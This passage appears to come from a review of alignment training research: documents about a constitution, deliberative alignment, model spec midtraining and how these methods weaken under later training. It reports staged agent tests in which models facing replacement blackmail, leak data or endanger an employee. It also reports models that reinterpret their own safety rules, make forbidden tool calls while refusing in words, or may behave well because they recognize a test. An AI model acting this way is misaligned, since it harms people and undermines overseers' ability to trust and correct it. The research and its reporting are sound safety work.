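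### Documents, stories and unused tools

Before chat fine-tuning, Anthropic also trained base models on generated documents about the constitution, such as blog posts and podcast transcripts, and on stories about AIs that behave well. With a large set of these documents and stories, the blackmail rate fell from 65% to 19%, although the stories weren't written to resemble the tests. The 65% isn't comparable with the 22% above because it comes from a different starting model and a single type of test.

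In tests on a smaller model, Kutasov and colleagues found that the benefit lasted through later reinforcement learning on harmlessness tasks. They also found that models learned facts about the constitution better from documents than from chats with the same content.

The researchers also changed the chats used for reinforcement learning. They kept the users' harmful requests but added descriptions of tools, which the model never needed, and made the standing instructions longer and more varied. The model's conduct in the staged agent tests then improved faster during training. Because the requests stayed the same, this is the most direct evidence that the original data had covered too few settings. Anthropic calls the reduction in misconduct substantial in its summary but "small but significant" in its detailed results, which give no percentages. It is also impossible to tell whether the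 tools or the instructions helped, because the researchers changed both together.

### Deliberative alignment

OpenAI had already tried to teach models the rules behind refusals. OpenAI's *Deliberative alignment* (2024) describes a method for models that reason in writing before they answer:

1. Train a model to be helpful, without safety data.
2. Give it requests along with the relevant safety rules, and record its reasoning and answers.
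3. Remove the rules from the prompts and fine-tune the model on the recorded reasoning and answers, so that it learns to recall and apply the rules by itself.
4. Improve the reasoning through reinforcement learning, using a reward model that can see the rules.

OpenAI reported "strong generalization" to unfamiliar safety scenarios. Its example was a request written in ROT13, a code that shifts each letter 13 places through the alphabet. OpenAI's o1 decoded the request, recognized that the user wanted to hide from the police, and refused. The announcement gives no success rates by language or encoding and doesn't specify whether the safety data included coded requests, so it doesn't establish that refusals carried over to languages or encodings absent from that data.

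According to the announcement, o1 resisted more attempts to get harmful answers than GPT-4o did and refused fewer harmless requests that sounded dangerous. In *On deliberative alignment*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz cautioned that people had designed those attempts for models without this training, so new ones might work better.

In later experiments with open models, some old behaviour remained after the training. Pathmanathan and Huang (2026), in *Deliberative Alignment is Deep, but Uncertainty Remains*, trained six small chat models on safety reasoning from larger ones. The small models still gave unsafe answers, and their activations during those answers stayed closer to the original chat model's. Yet for many of the same requests, at least five of eight attempts were safe, so the models had learned to reason about safety but didn't always do it well enough to refuse.

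Pathmanathan and Huang then generated eight answers to each request and picked the one whose activations least resembled the original model's. Successful attacks fell by 28% to 35% on three benchmarks. Scores also fell by 7.6% on school mathematics and 11.4% on general knowledge, though Pathmanathan and Huang describe the loss of usefulness as minimal. The loss could be much larger depending on the teacher model. Qwen2.5 14B lost about half its general ability when it learned from a model with 1.5 billion parameters.

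A model that learns safety reasoning only in English may later have to reason in another language. Al Sahili suggests that translated reasoning helps by removing this mismatch, although the measured benefit was small.

### Model spec midtraining

In *Model Spec Midtraining*, Li, Wichers and colleagues (2026) teach a model about its intended behaviour before showing it examples. A model spec is a document that sets out how a model should behave, like Anthropic's constitution. After pretraining, the model trains on generated documents that discuss the spec and the reasons behind it. It then learns from chats that demonstrate the behaviour.

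An experiment by Li and colleagues shows why the order might matter. They first trained two copies of the Llama 3.1 8B base model on different documents about an assistant's cheese preferences. One set explained the preferences by a liking for affordable things, the other by a liking for American things. They then trained both copies on the same chats, in which the assistant preferred some cheeses to others, such as cream cheese to Brie.

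After the same chats about cheese, the first model preferred cheaper options in art, transport and fashion, and the second took more pro-American political positions, although the chats mentioned none of these subjects. The documents influenced which broader value the model learned from the chats, and they had less effect without them.

The researchers then tested the method on agents. Qwen models managed a company's email, learned they might be replaced, and could leak data or put an employee in danger to prevent it. All the fine-tuning examples were short chats without tools. The table shows the rate of harmful conduct.

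| Training | Qwen2.5 32B | Qwen3 32B |
|---|---|---|
| Neither documents nor safety chats | 68% | 54% |
| Safety chats with written reasoning | 48% | 14% |
| Documents, then safety chats | 5% | 7% |

The chats with written reasoning follow the supervised stage of deliberative alignment. Training on these chats alone removed about 30% of the harmful conduct in Qwen2.5 and 74% in Qwen3, so good conduct carried over from chat to agents, though unevenly. Adding the documents made the chats far more effective. With enough chats, however, Qwen3's harmful conduct came close to zero even without the documents, so for that model the documents mainly reduced the number of examples needed, by a factor of about ten.

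Li and colleagues also compared explaining the reasons for rules with making the rules more detailed. They wrote three specs around the same five rules. One gave only the rules, one explained the values behind them, and one broke them into many smaller rules. The two longer specs were equal in length, and all three models trained on the same amount of text.

Adding explanations and adding smaller, detailed rules both reduced harmful conduct. Explanations worked better at stopping models from reinterpreting their own safety rules to justify causing harm. In Qwen2.5, the rate of this fell from 20% to 2% with explanations and to 12% with smaller rules. This comparison tests the value of reasons more fairly than Anthropic's does, because it controls for length.

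### Where the effect weakens

Training on documents seems to have little effect when later training conflicts with them. In *Stress-testing Alignment Midtraining*, Baines, Bostock and colleagues (2026) invented a job in which a model assigns crews to trading voyages, either by following a charter of fair rules or by choosing the cheapest crew. They trained GLM-4.5-Air, an open model with about 110 billion parameters, on 190 million tokens about the charter, then on 8,192 examples in which following the charter also meant choosing the cheapest crew.

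When the motives later conflicted, the model followed the charter 90% of the time. Replacing just 164 of the examples with ones that favoured the cheapest crew lowered this to 13%. In conversation, the model still described and endorsed the charter about as often as before, so a chat test would have missed the change. Similarly, some models refuse in words while making a forbidden tool call.

Baines and colleagues also tested whether documents could teach rules that the fine-tuning examples left out. Documents raised GLM's rate of following these rules from 19% to 53%, but raised Gemma 3 27B's only from 26% to 37%. The gains shrank when the documents described the rules without showing a model applying them, so explanations didn't fully replace examples. The drop from 90% to 13% is too large to dismiss easily, although the task is artificial and the researchers ran most conditions only once.

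In OpenAI's *How far does alignment midtraining generalize?* (2026), a model trained on documents about AIs that make good choices did no better on agent tests, on average, than a model trained without them. OpenAI trained a model similar to its o4-mini on 340 million tokens of these documents, taken from *Alignment Pretraining*, then added reasoning training without safety data. The model did better on multiple-choice questions close to the documents. On most chat tests, documents about AIs that behave badly helped as much as documents about AIs that behave well.

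That result is consistent with the Qwen experiments. OpenAI used stories about particular decisions instead of explanations of a spec, and it gave the model no chats demonstrating good conduct. Documents alone had also helped the Qwen models much less than documents and chats together.

Later training can weaken what a model has learned from documents even when it doesn't contradict them. *It's Just a Small Weapon* (2026) also studied models with the cheese and pro-America preferences. After reinforcement learning on harmless prompts, the cheese preference remained at 90.0% to 99.7%, but the pro-America preference ended between 18.8% and 89.0%. Ordinary coding training did not increase harmful conduct in agent tests, which afterwards was 7.0% in models trained on assigned rules and 3.0% in models trained on rules grounded in values. Harmful conduct did rise when the training rewarded misbehaviour.

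### Staged tests and suspicious models

Most of the evidence on Claude comes from three types of scenario that Anthropic designed, ran on its own models and scored. Kutasov and colleagues acknowledge that a score of zero in these scenarios doesn't rule out harmful conduct elsewhere. Outsiders can't repeat the training on Claude, but the Qwen experiments provide some support from open models.

A model may also behave well because it recognizes a likely test. Kutasov and colleagues chose models whose pretraining ended before Anthropic published the scenarios, so the pretraining data couldn't have included them. The models could still have recognized that a situation looked staged, and the researchers don't report how often this happened. Training on documents about AI safety could make such recognition more likely. OpenAI didn't test this explanation in its own experiment either.

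### Whether helpfulness was measured too

Neither Anthropic's account nor the summary of the Qwen experiments includes helpfulness scores, so these results wouldn't show whether a model that avoids blackmail had also become worse at ordinary work.

In 2026, Google DeepMind adapted two training methods to Gemini 3 Flash, one using documents about good traits and the other using single-turn chats that demonstrated them. The chats improved conduct on all four of its safety tests, two of which involved tools, and the documents helped on most of them. Scores for coding and for the quality of ordinary answers stayed mostly flat. The team had used one of the four safety tests to improve its method, so its result on that test is less independent than the others.

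In an early version, examples of asking for clarification taught the model to ask for it even when the question was "What is 1+1?". Training on documents also severely reduced models' abilities in many attempts, and the team sometimes had to work out whether a model had declined a harmful tool call or had forgotten how to call tools. Mixing in ordinary chat data helped prevent such damage.

Jagadeesh and colleagues used conversations instead of special documents. They added a small amount of reinforcement learning on these conversations, rewarding traits such as honesty, openness to correction and concern for human welfare. Their model did better on 44 of 53 benchmarks, including tests of harmful conduct by agents, than a model given the same amount of training without the conversations. This count shows how widely the training helped but not how much.

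Training on health conversations alone reduced deception and cheating on unrelated tasks. In the opposite experiment, training without any health or science conversations still improved medical answers. Good conduct and useful advice therefore both spread beyond the subjects in the added data, despite the theoretical argument that safe behaviour is harder to carry to new tasks.

The model also became harder to push into bad behaviour with hostile prompts. Prompts for better health advice helped it about as much as they helped the comparison model. But the health tests reward both avoiding dangerous mistakes and giving useful advice, so they can't show which of the two behaviours spread further.
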